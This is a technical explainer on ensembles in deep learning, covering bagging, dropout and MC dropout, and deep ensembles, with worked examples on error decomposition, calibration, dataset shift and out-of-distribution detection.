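# Ensembles and model averaging in deep learning, from bagging to deep ensembles

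## Bagging and dropout: averaging many networks to reduce error

An ensemble combines several trained models, its members, usually by averaging their predictions. The average tends to err less than a typical member, and the prediction is often unreliable on inputs where the members disagree. Forecasters used the idea long before deep learning. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) was an early paper applying it to neural networks, to reduce the error that remained after tuning a single network. An ensemble of ten members takes ten times as much training as a single network, and every prediction takes ten runs.

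A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero (a rectified linear unit). Training starts from random weights. They cannot all start at zero, because the units in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) would then receive the same corrections and stay identical. Training works through the examples in small random batches. After each batch, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Two runs from different random starts end at different weights and make somewhat different mistakes.

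A classification network produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps a score s of 0 to a probability of 0.5 and a large positive score to nearly 1. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class.

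### Bagging

An ensemble of identical models is no better than a single model, so the models must differ. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, produced different models from a single dataset and a single training method, using a procedure he called bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". Bagging trains each model on its own sample of N examples, drawn at random with replacement from the N training examples, so some examples appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. It then averages the models' predictions, or takes a vote if the models output only class labels. The chance that a sample omits a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 1/e for large N, so each model misses about 37% of the data.

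*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) presents bagging in its chapter on regularization, which means any change to training intended to reduce error on new data, even if it increases error on the training data. The book's example is a detector for the digit 8, trained on resamples of a dataset that contains one 8, one 6 and one 9. One resample contains the 8 twice and omits the 9, so the model trained on it learns to look for the top loop, which distinguishes the 8 from the 6. Another resample repeats the 9 and omits the 6, so its model learns to look for the bottom loop. Each rule is unreliable on its own because a 9 also has a top loop and a 6 also has a bottom one. The average of the two models reaches full confidence only when both loops are present.

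Breiman's experiments used decision trees, which classify a case through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Across eleven datasets, the vote of 50 bagged trees cut the error rate on test data by 6% to 77% relative to a single tree. On one simulated dataset, where the lowest possible error rate was 14%, most of the gain came from the first ten trees. A single tree was wrong 29.1% of the time, ten bagged trees 21.8%, 25 trees 19.4%, and both 50 and 100 trees 19.3%.

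When Breiman bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the label of the most similar training case, their error rates stayed the same to the first decimal on all six datasets he tried. He attributed this to stability, since leaving out a third of the data rarely changes the label a nearest-neighbour classifier gives, so the resampled models are nearly identical. Bagging can even make stable methods slightly worse, because each model learns from a poorer version of the data and averaging has little variation to remove. Breiman counted neural networks among the unstable methods, which bagging can improve.

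### The variance and covariance of the errors

Goodfellow and colleagues use a short calculation to make the role of variation exact. In it, k members each predict a number. Each member's error is zero on average and has variance v, so its expected square is v. The errors of any two members have covariance c, which is the expected value of their product and measures how much the two tend to err in the same direction.

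The error of the averaged prediction is the sum of the k errors divided by k. Squaring the sum produces k squared terms, each worth v in expectation, and k(k − 1) cross terms, each worth c. Dividing by k² gives the expected squared error of the ensemble:

v/k + (k − 1)c/k

With v = 1 and five members, this comes to 0.2 if the errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), 0.6 if c = 0.5, and 1 if the members always make the same error (c = 1).

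| Members (v = 1) | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |

The middle column shows the limit of averaging. The formula can be rewritten as c + (v − c)/k, where only the second term shrinks as k grows, so the error does not fall below c. If all the members learned the same mistake from the same mislabelled photographs, that mistake is part of c and averaging does not remove it. After the first handful of members, the choice of training method therefore matters more than the size of the ensemble. At c = 0.5, going from 10 to 100 members reduces the error by 0.045, while lowering c to 0.3 with ten members would reduce it by 0.18.

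### At least as good as which member?

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude from the formula that the ensemble will on average do at least as well as any of its members. This is true in their set-up, because every member has the same expected error v and the covariance c cannot exceed v, but it is not true in general. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 10 and 12. The ensemble predicts 11, for a squared error of 1. The members' squared errors are 0 and 4, which average 2, so the ensemble's error is lower than the members' average but higher than the first member's.

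Krogh and Vedelsby showed in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) that the squared error of an averaged prediction equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. In the example, both members lie 1 away from the ensemble's prediction of 11, so the disagreement is 1 and the ensemble's squared error is 2 − 1 = 1. Since disagreement is never negative, the ensemble's squared error can never exceed the average of its members'. Disagreement is attractive as a warning sign because one can measure it without knowing any true answers. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that large disagreement implies a large average error among the members, but small disagreement doesn't imply a small error, since the members may all be wrong in the same way.

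Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite this identity to explain why all ensembles work, when it holds only for squared error and the arithmetic mean. The weaker guarantee, that an ensemble does no worse than its members do on average, holds for any convex loss, meaning one for which the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Squared error and NLL are both convex. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, showed that with a convex loss and interchangeable members, adding a member never raises the expected loss. An ensemble of k members is the average of the k smaller ensembles that each leave one member out, so by convexity its loss is at most the average loss of those smaller ensembles. If some members are known beforehand to be much better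 than others, the members are not interchangeable, and Mattei and Garreau advise a weighted average.

The error rate is not a convex loss, so an ensemble can have a higher error rate than its members have on average. In Breiman's example, an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9, and a training method produces models that choose class 1 60% of the time. A single model is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A majority vote over many such models chooses class 1 every time and is right with probability 0.9. If only 40% of the models choose class 1, the vote chooses class 2 every time and is right with probability 0.1, compared with 0.42 for a single model. Mattei and Garreau averaged randomly altered versions of a small network that separates melanomas from harmless skin growths. As they added versions, NLL fell steadily but accuracy showed no clear trend, because it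 rose on the images where the ensemble was converging on the right answer and fell on the others.

### Variety without resampling

Unlike decision trees, neural networks often benefit from averaging even when they all train on the same dataset, as Goodfellow and colleagues remark. Differences in random starting weights, batch order or training settings are often enough to make their errors partly independent. Resampling the data is therefore optional, and later experiments found that it can make ensembles of deep networks worse.

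Averaging reliably improves almost any algorithm but requires more computation, so scientific benchmarks usually compare single models. But the winners of machine learning contests usually average dozens of models, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, as the winners of the Netflix Grand Prize for film recommendations did. Ensembles also differ in purpose. Boosting adds members one after another to build a combined model that can fit more complicated patterns than any single member, whereas bagging aims to make the combined model less prone to overfitting, that is, to learning accidents of the training data.

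### Dropout as bagging with shared weights

Large networks take a lot of computation to train and run, which limits how many can be averaged. Goodfellow and colleagues say that network ensembles usually have five to ten members, and mention a team that won a major image-recognition contest with six. Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, approximates a far larger ensemble within one network.

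For each training example, dropout draws a new random mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for every input and hidden unit. It multiplies each unit's output by its entry, so a zero switches the unit off. Typically an input stays on with probability 0.8 and a hidden unit with probability 0.5. The thinned network then makes its prediction, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss as usual. Each mask picks out a subnetwork, and a network with n input and hidden units has 2^n of them, which is 16 for four units and more than a million for twenty.

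Each step thus trains one subnetwork on one random batch of data, loosely resembling how bagging trains each model on its own resample. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) list the differences in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*. The subnetworks share their weights, unlike the independent models in bagging, so a step that trains one subnetwork changes many others. Bagging also trains every model until it stops improving, whereas nearly all the subnetworks are never trained directly and rely entirely on weights learned by training the others. Finally, there are too many subnetworks to run them all at prediction time, so dropout needs a faster way to approximate their average.

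Dropout adds little computation to each training step, since it needs only one random number per unit, and the trained network runs at its normal speed. However, Goodfellow and colleagues note that because dropout limits what a network can learn, the best results usually require a much larger network and many more training steps. With very large datasets, the gain may not justify the extra computation, and with very few labelled examples, dropout works less well than some alternatives.

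### The weight scaling rule

The shortcut is to multiply the weights leaving each unit by the probability that the unit was on during training, then run the network once with every unit on. For example, a probability of 1/2 means halving the weights. This keeps the total input to each unit close to its average during training.

In a network with one input, one weight and a logistic output, if the input is included with probability 1/2, halving the weight gives the normalized geometric mean of the two subnetworks' predictions. Let the input be 1 and the weight 2. With the input on, the score is 2 and the probability is 0.881. With it off, the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 0.690. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.664, and the geometric mean for the other class is 0.244. These do not add up to one, so they must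 be normalized, and dividing 0.664 by their sum gives 0.731. Halving the weight gives a score of 1, and the logistic function of 1 is also 0.731.

The two results match because taking a renormalised geometric mean of logistic probabilities is equivalent to averaging the scores behind them. Here the average score is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the same score the halved weight produces. Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The Dropout Learning Algorithm*, proved that this holds for any single logistic unit, with any number of inputs and any probabilities of inclusion. Goodfellow and colleagues show the same for a softmax layer and note that the rule is also exact for deep networks with linear hidden units.

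The equality no longer holds when hidden units are nonlinear. Take a rectified linear unit with two inputs of 1 and weights of 1 and −1. Over the four masks, its sum is 0, 1, −1 or 0, so its output is 0, 1, 0 or 0, which averages 0.25. With both weights halved, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the output is 0. The rule is therefore an approximation in a real network. The textbook gives no theoretical reason to expect a good approximation in deep nonlinear networks, but Baldi and Sadowski derive error estimates for networks of logistic units and find that the errors tend to cancel from layer to layer.

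### Tests of the ensemble interpretation

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the weight-scaling approximation on networks with only 20 hidden units, so that they could run all 2^20 subnetworks and compute the true averages. They trained 50 such networks on each of seven two-class problems, including telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 and one kind of forest from another. The error rate under weight scaling did not differ significantly from the error rate under the exact geometric mean on any of the seven problems. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean also made little difference, changing the error rate by at most 0.75 percentage points. This is good evidence that the approximation works for small networks, but large networks have too many subnetworks to repeat the test.

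Warde-Farley and colleagues then asked whether sharing weights does more than save computation. On the standard task of recognising handwritten digits, their best dropout network had a test error of 1.06%. Using the same settings, they trained 360 separate networks, each on its own resample of the data and with one fixed mask throughout. Averaging all 360 gave an error of 1.66%, so sharing weights itself seems to reduce error. This is likely because a hidden unit has to become useful in many contexts when the units it works with keep changing, as Hinton and colleagues had suggested. The experiment is too limited to support Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that dropout improves on ensembles of independent models. The 360 networks were permanently missing some of their units, and they used settings that Warde-Farley and colleagues had chosen for dropout, a weakness they acknowledge. The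 comparison did not include an ensemble of complete networks that were each well tuned.

One experiment tests a rival explanation, that dropout works simply because noise during training makes a network robust. Warde-Farley and colleagues compared dropout with a control they called "dropout boosting". It draws the same random masks as dropout and also adjusts only the current subnetwork's weights at each step, but it adjusts them to improve the prediction of the whole ensemble rather than the subnetwork's own. If noise explained dropout's benefit, both methods should help equally. Across 50 matched sets of training settings, dropout consistently beat ordinary training, while dropout boosting did little better on average, with no statistically significant difference from ordinary training. So noise alone is not enough, and the benefit appears when each subnetwork has to do well by itself,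 as each model in bagging does. This supports the ensemble interpretation of dropout, though the experiment covered only a single task and networks with two hidden layers.

### MC dropout

Weight scaling gives one prediction and doesn't show how much the subnetworks disagree. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed measuring that disagreement by leaving dropout on after training. This method, called MC dropout (for Monte Carlo, the general name for methods that estimate by random sampling), runs the same input through the network several times with a new mask each time. It takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. The paper justified the method using Bayesian inference, which works with a probability distribution over possible models instead of picking a single best one. It argued that training with dropout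 approximates such an inference, so each random pass acts as a draw from the distribution.

The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, but every pass takes as much computation as an ordinary prediction. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, uses 100 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for two-class problems, uses 200, and its results with 50 or 500 passes were not significantly different.

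It is unsettled whether the sampled mean also predicts better than weight scaling. Goodfellow and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which weight scaling classified more accurately than sampling, even with 1,000 subnetworks, but they also cite Gal and Ghahramani for models that did better with just twenty samples. They conclude that the better method depends on the problem. McAllester (2017) also leaves the question open in the lecture slides *Regularization*. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), one ordinary pass classified 93.0% of 600 test images correctly and the mean of 20 dropout passes classified 92.7% correctly, a difference of two images. Accuracy alone gives little reason to run the extra passes, but they show the spread of the predictions, which a single pass cannot.

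## Deep ensembles: training several networks to get calibrated probabilities

A deep ensemble trains several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and averages the probabilities they output, whereas MC dropout gets all its predictions from one trained network. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method as an easy way to get trustworthy probabilities, so they judged it by both its accuracy and whether its confidence was justified.

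### Calibration and scoring rules

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence should have that label. Accuracy is a separate property. A model that is right on 94% of images but assigns 99.9% confidence to every prediction is accurate but overconfident. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 10% on every image is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the class of any image.

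A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The useless model above gets a perfect ECE of zero, so researchers also use proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. It is proper if only the true probability gets the best expected score.

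NLL is a proper scoring rule. So is the Brier score, which takes the squared difference between each class's stated probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest) and averages it over the classes. Lower is better for both. Suppose that images of a certain kind show a cat 70% of the time and a dog otherwise:

| Stated probability of "cat" | Expected NLL | Expected Brier score |
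|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 |

Accuracy is the same for the second and third rows, because both forecasts give "cat" the highest probability. NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. It is 6.9 when the true class gets a probability of 0.001, about ten times its value at 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

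Training can cause overconfidence. The NLL of a training example keeps falling as the probability of its true class approaches 1, so training can keep raising the scores long after the network classifies every training example correctly. The network then also gives inflated scores to its mistakes on new images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) attributes overconfidence to probabilities that are too concentrated on one class. It spreads them out with temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

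*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) gives a more basic reason. Many different weight settings fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs, and ordinary training finds only one of them. An ensemble keeps some of these differences, which temperature scaling cannot recover because it applies the same correction to every input.

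### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Use a proper scoring rule as the training loss. Classification networks that train on NLL already do.
2. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each training example, this moves every input value by 1% of its range in whichever direction raises the loss, then trains on the altered example with the original label. The aim is to make predictions change smoothly around the training data.
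3. Train five networks independently, each from its own random starting weights, on the whole training set in its own random order.
4. Average the five sets of probabilities with equal weights.

The second step mattered least. It helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size, but its benefit on photographs of house numbers shrank as the ensemble grew, and it made no significant difference on regression problems.

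The recipe leaves out bagging's resampling because resampling would leave each network with only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments, bagging made the results worse.

### Regression: a mean and a variance

A regression network normally outputs one number and trains on squared error, which says nothing about how far off the number might be. In the recipe, the network outputs two numbers for each input, a mean μ and a variance σ². Its loss is the NLL of the true value y under a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Leaving out a constant, this is

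(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term penalises large variances, and the second penalises errors less when the predicted variance is large. If the prediction is off by 2, for instance, the loss is 2 with a variance of 1, about 1.19 with a variance of 4 and 1.51 with a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here.

The ensemble then combines its M members as follows:

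- combined mean: μ\* = the average of the members' means μₘ
- combined variance: σ\*² = the average of (σₘ² + μₘ²), minus μ\*²

In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) write the variance in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. It is the average of the members' variances plus the average squared distance between each member's mean and the combined mean. The second part is the disagreement term in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity.

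If two members predict means of 2 and 4, each with variance 1, the combined mean is 3 and the combined variance is (1 + 4 + 1 + 16)/2 − 9 = 2. Of this, 1 comes from the members' own variance and 1 from their disagreement. If both had predicted a mean of 3, the combined variance would be 1. This summary can mislead when the members' means are far apart. With means of 0 and 10, it centres on 5, a value to which both members assign little probability.

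Deep ensembles need both a learned variance and multiple networks. A common shortcut was to train several ordinary networks on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on the Year Prediction MSD dataset, and the ranges that should have contained 80% of the true values contained only 20%. On the Boston housing data, learning the variance helped far more than adding networks: the shortcut had a negative log-likelihood of 17.28 (lower is better), compared with 2.55 for a single network that learned its own variance and 2.41 for five such networks.

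### Classification: the same average from different members

In classification, averaging the probabilities can hide disagreement between members. Suppose that two members give two classes probabilities of 0.95/0.05 and 0.05/0.95, while another two both give 0.5/0.5. Each pair averages to 0.5/0.5, but only the first pair disagrees. The first pair may have learned different rules that conflict on this input, and more training data could settle which rule is right. The second pair's input might be a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, in which case more training data would not help.

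Entropy separates the two cases. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, as minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so 0.5/0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain prediction has 0. The entropy of the average splits exactly into the members' average entropy and a remainder, which is their disagreement:

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Members' own entropy | Disagreement |
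|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95/0.05 and 0.05/0.95 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Researchers call the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions aleatoric, meaning noise in the data, and the disagreement among members epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that these labels are a convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. Researchers also dispute how reliably disagreement among members detects a lack of knowledge.

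Disagreement is never negative, so the average is at least as spread out as its members are on average, which means that averaging lowers confidence. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, as single networks often are, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) shows that it typically harms calibration if they are already calibrated or underconfident. Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels, tend to be underconfident, and averaging them makes this worse. Calibration is therefore worth checking on held-out data after averaging, and temperature scaling can then correct any remaining miscalibration. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of three image-recognition networks classified 82.19% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.67% for a single network, and temperature scaling improved the ensemble's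 calibration further.

### The original results

In their largest test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained up to ten copies of a network called Inception on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the class given the highest probability is wrong.

| Networks | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
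| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Most of the gain came from the first five networks. The Brier score is a squared error, so it should follow Goodfellow and colleagues' formula c + (v − c)/k. The scores for one and two networks imply that c is 0.271, and the formula then predicts 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten, almost exactly the measured values. As more networks of this kind are added, the score should therefore approach 0.271. This test didn't compare ensembles with another method because of the computation required. On the smaller digit and house-number datasets, ensembles beat MC dropout on accuracy, NLL and Brier score.

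The regression experiments compared five-member ensembles of small networks, each with a single hidden layer, with the published results for MC dropout on ten standard datasets. The ensembles' NLL was lower on eight datasets and nearly equal on the other two. Their root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, was higher on eight of the ten, although the margins of error mostly overlapped. On the Energy dataset, for example, the ensemble's NLL was 1.38 against 1.99 for MC dropout, but its root-mean-square error was 2.09 against 1.66.

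Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the larger errors to training on NLL instead of squared error. Their appendix supports this for the Energy data, where five networks trained on squared error had an error of 1.61, slightly lower than MC dropout's. But the NLL of those networks was 9.54. The better loss may therefore depend on whether the user needs only a point prediction or also an estimate of its uncertainty.

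The last set of tests used inputs from outside the training classes. Networks trained on handwritten digits were given images of letters, for which every possible answer is wrong. As the ensemble grew, its probabilities on the letters became more spread out. MC dropout's probabilities spread out much more slowly, and it stayed almost certain about some letters. The ensemble was also weak on the letter I, which looks like a 1 and produced the most agreement among its members.

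### Calibration when the data change

Letters are an extreme case. More often, the classes stay the same while the inputs become less like the training data, for example because a camera lens gets dirty. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well models stay calibrated under such changes, called dataset shift. They rotated and moved handwritten digits, and applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also used newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics and 37 million records of online advertisements, in which they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones.

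The methods included a single network with and without temperature scaling, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a spread for each weight. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. The table gives median results over all corrupted versions of the two photograph datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE |
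|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| MC dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 |

Ensembles ranked first on most measures and datasets, and their lead in calibration was largest under heavy corruption. Five members were enough to get most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters (the units that scan an image for patterns) was no better calibrated under medium or heavy shift, so added capacity alone does not seem to explain the result.

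Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but lost much of its benefit as the shift grew, because it fits its temperature to unshifted data. On the advertising records, its Brier score was worse than the uncorrected network's. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) likewise found that calibration error rose under shift in every model it examined, even after temperature scaling.

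Ensembles did not always do best. SVI performed best on shifted digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones, but was hard to apply to larger problems. On the advertising records, MC dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the entries were random. Even the best method could be badly wrong. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed ten known classes with 60 unknown ones, fewer than 65% of the predictions the ensemble made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

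A smaller rerun in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much overconfidence can remain. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a four-member ensemble lowered ECE from 0.034 to 0.007. On the most heavily corrupted images, it lowered ECE from 0.323 to 0.206, so its confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points. Its accuracy on those images was 57.5%, about the same as MC dropout's 57.8%, but MC dropout had a higher ECE of 0.251. The comparison may be unfair to MC dropout, since Zamyatin and colleagues used only four passes and switched dropout on only after training. The ensemble's members disagreed nearly five times as much on the corrupted images as on the clean ones, which was a warning sign, but the disagreement didn't lower the ensemble's confidence enough to match its accuracy.

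### Why separate starts help

Ensembles and MC dropout both average many predictions, so the difference between them is probably how varied those predictions are. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured that variety directly in *Deep Ensembles*. They compared networks trained from separate random starts with variations on one trained network, made by applying dropout, randomly changing its weights, or taking checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a single training run.

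Fort and colleagues compared predictions as well as weights, because networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. They found that variations on one network could be far from it in weight space and still make similar predictions. Networks trained from separate initializations gave different answers on more images than variations of similar accuracy did, and this gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

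The difference was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, comparing five predictions from each method. Disagreement was 0.384 between separate runs, 0.153 between checkpoints from one run, and from 0.034 to 0.155 for methods that sample weights around one solution. Averaging five nearly identical predictions leaves the confidence almost unchanged, which would explain why such methods stay overconfident under distribution shift.

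Researchers often picture this as a landscape in which height is the training loss. Separate runs end in different valleys, or loss basins, and the straight line between two solutions passes through higher loss. Curved paths of low loss connect the valleys, but the predictions change considerably along them. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights and the order of the training data both added variety, with the starting weights contributing more. Even separate runs made more similar predictions than networks with unrelated errors would, so they share some error that averaging does not remove.

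Researchers disagree over whether a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called it non-Bayesian because Bayesian averaging assumes that one candidate model is correct and accounts for uncertainty about which one, whereas an ensemble combines models into a stronger one. Wilson and Izmailov reply that retraining the same design finds several of the plausible solutions a Bayesian average should include. Hoffmann and Elster derive the regression formulas from Bayesian assumptions, but call the approximation crude because it reduces a distribution over weights to a few points.

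### The cost

Storage and the computation needed for training and prediction all grow with the number of members. Zamyatin and colleagues' four-member ensemble had 44.7 million weights and took 75 minutes to train, compared with 11.2 million weights and 15 minutes for a single network. The members are independent, so they can train at the same time on separate machines, which shortens the wait but leaves the total computation unchanged. MC dropout trains and stores only one network, but still has to run it several times for each prediction.

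Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, but they note that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. They also recommend comparing methods at equal computation, since ensembles owe much of their apparent lead to the extra training. When a model is so large that even one training run takes a lot of computation, needing five times as much can rule the method out, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less.

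## Out-of-distribution detection and the comparison with one larger network

An ensemble's extra computation is easiest to justify if it provides something a single network cannot. The benefit most often proposed is the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested with letters. Later studies have compared ensembles with single networks of the same size, with networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty, and with larger ordinary networks.

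### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. An OOD detector gives every input an uncertainty score, such as the disagreement among an ensemble's members, and treats the highest-scoring inputs as unfamiliar. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the training data are photos of certain dog breeds, a photo of another breed is near-OOD because it resembles them, and a close-up of woven cloth is far-OOD because it looks quite different.

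*probly* compared a single image-recognition network with 23 other methods on ImageNet, averaging results over three runs. The near-OOD images showed objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them easy to confuse with those classes. The far-OOD images showed surface textures and wild species. The benchmark also tested selective prediction, in which a model withholds a growing share of its most uncertain predictions. The last column gives the average accuracy on the remaining images.

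| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.914 |
| MC dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.921 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Same ten networks, range-based score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 |

The ensemble clearly beat the single network on far-OOD images but had only a small lead on near-OOD images. Only six of the 23 other methods beat the single network at selective prediction, and the best of them, the ensemble, did so by less than one percentage point. Temperature scaling, which adds almost no computation, beat the ensemble on near-OOD images and achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on far-OOD images, but it made selective prediction worse.

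The last row of the table uses the same ten networks with a different score. The lowest and highest probabilities that any network gives a class set the bounds for that class. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that a prediction within those bounds can have. On near-OOD images, changing the score raised AUROC by 0.017, while going from one network to ten had raised it by only 0.006.

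The ImageNet results may understate how much ensembles can help. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training, so they lacked the variety that separate random initializations add. On CIFAR-10, where each member had its own random initialization, the ensemble raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.872 to 0.901 and far-OOD AUROC from 0.912 to 0.928.

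A single network can also learn to estimate this kind of uncertainty directly. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, trained a network called MoDEX to output a distribution over class probabilities instead of one set of probabilities. The distribution is a weighted mixture with one component per class. All components share the same evidence, but each adds support for its own class. The uncertainty score is the spread of the whole mixture.

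After training on CIFAR-10, MoDEX scored 91.6 out of 100 at detecting images of house numbers, and an ensemble of five networks scored 84.8. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar test images, so they are not comparable with the AUROC figures above. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in other classes, the two methods almost tied at 89.28 and 89.15. The ensemble was slightly more accurate and slightly better at detecting its own mistakes, but took 2.5 times as long to run.

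This is good evidence that an ensemble is not always the best detector, but it comes from one training set. In *probly*, two earlier methods that train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities did worse than the ordinary single network on all three measures. The benchmark did not include MoDEX.

### What disagreement adds to the members' own uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned whether disagreement detects unfamiliar data. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. As with entropy, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and another gives 0.5/0.5, the ensemble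 averages them to 0.7/0.3, which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The members' uncertainty averages 0.34, and the remaining 0.08 is disagreement.

If disagreement helps detect unfamiliar data beyond what the members' own uncertainty reveals, it should be higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) images than on in-distribution images with the same member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, each with five members. Disagreement was higher on OOD images overall, but among images with the same average member uncertainty, it was nearly identical for the two groups. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

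A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose disagreement averages 0.02 on images where the members are confident and 0.15 on images where they are unsure, whether the images are in-distribution or OOD. If members are unsure about 10% of in-distribution images and 40% of OOD images, average disagreement rises from 0.033 to 0.072. The rise comes entirely from the larger share of images about which each member is unsure.

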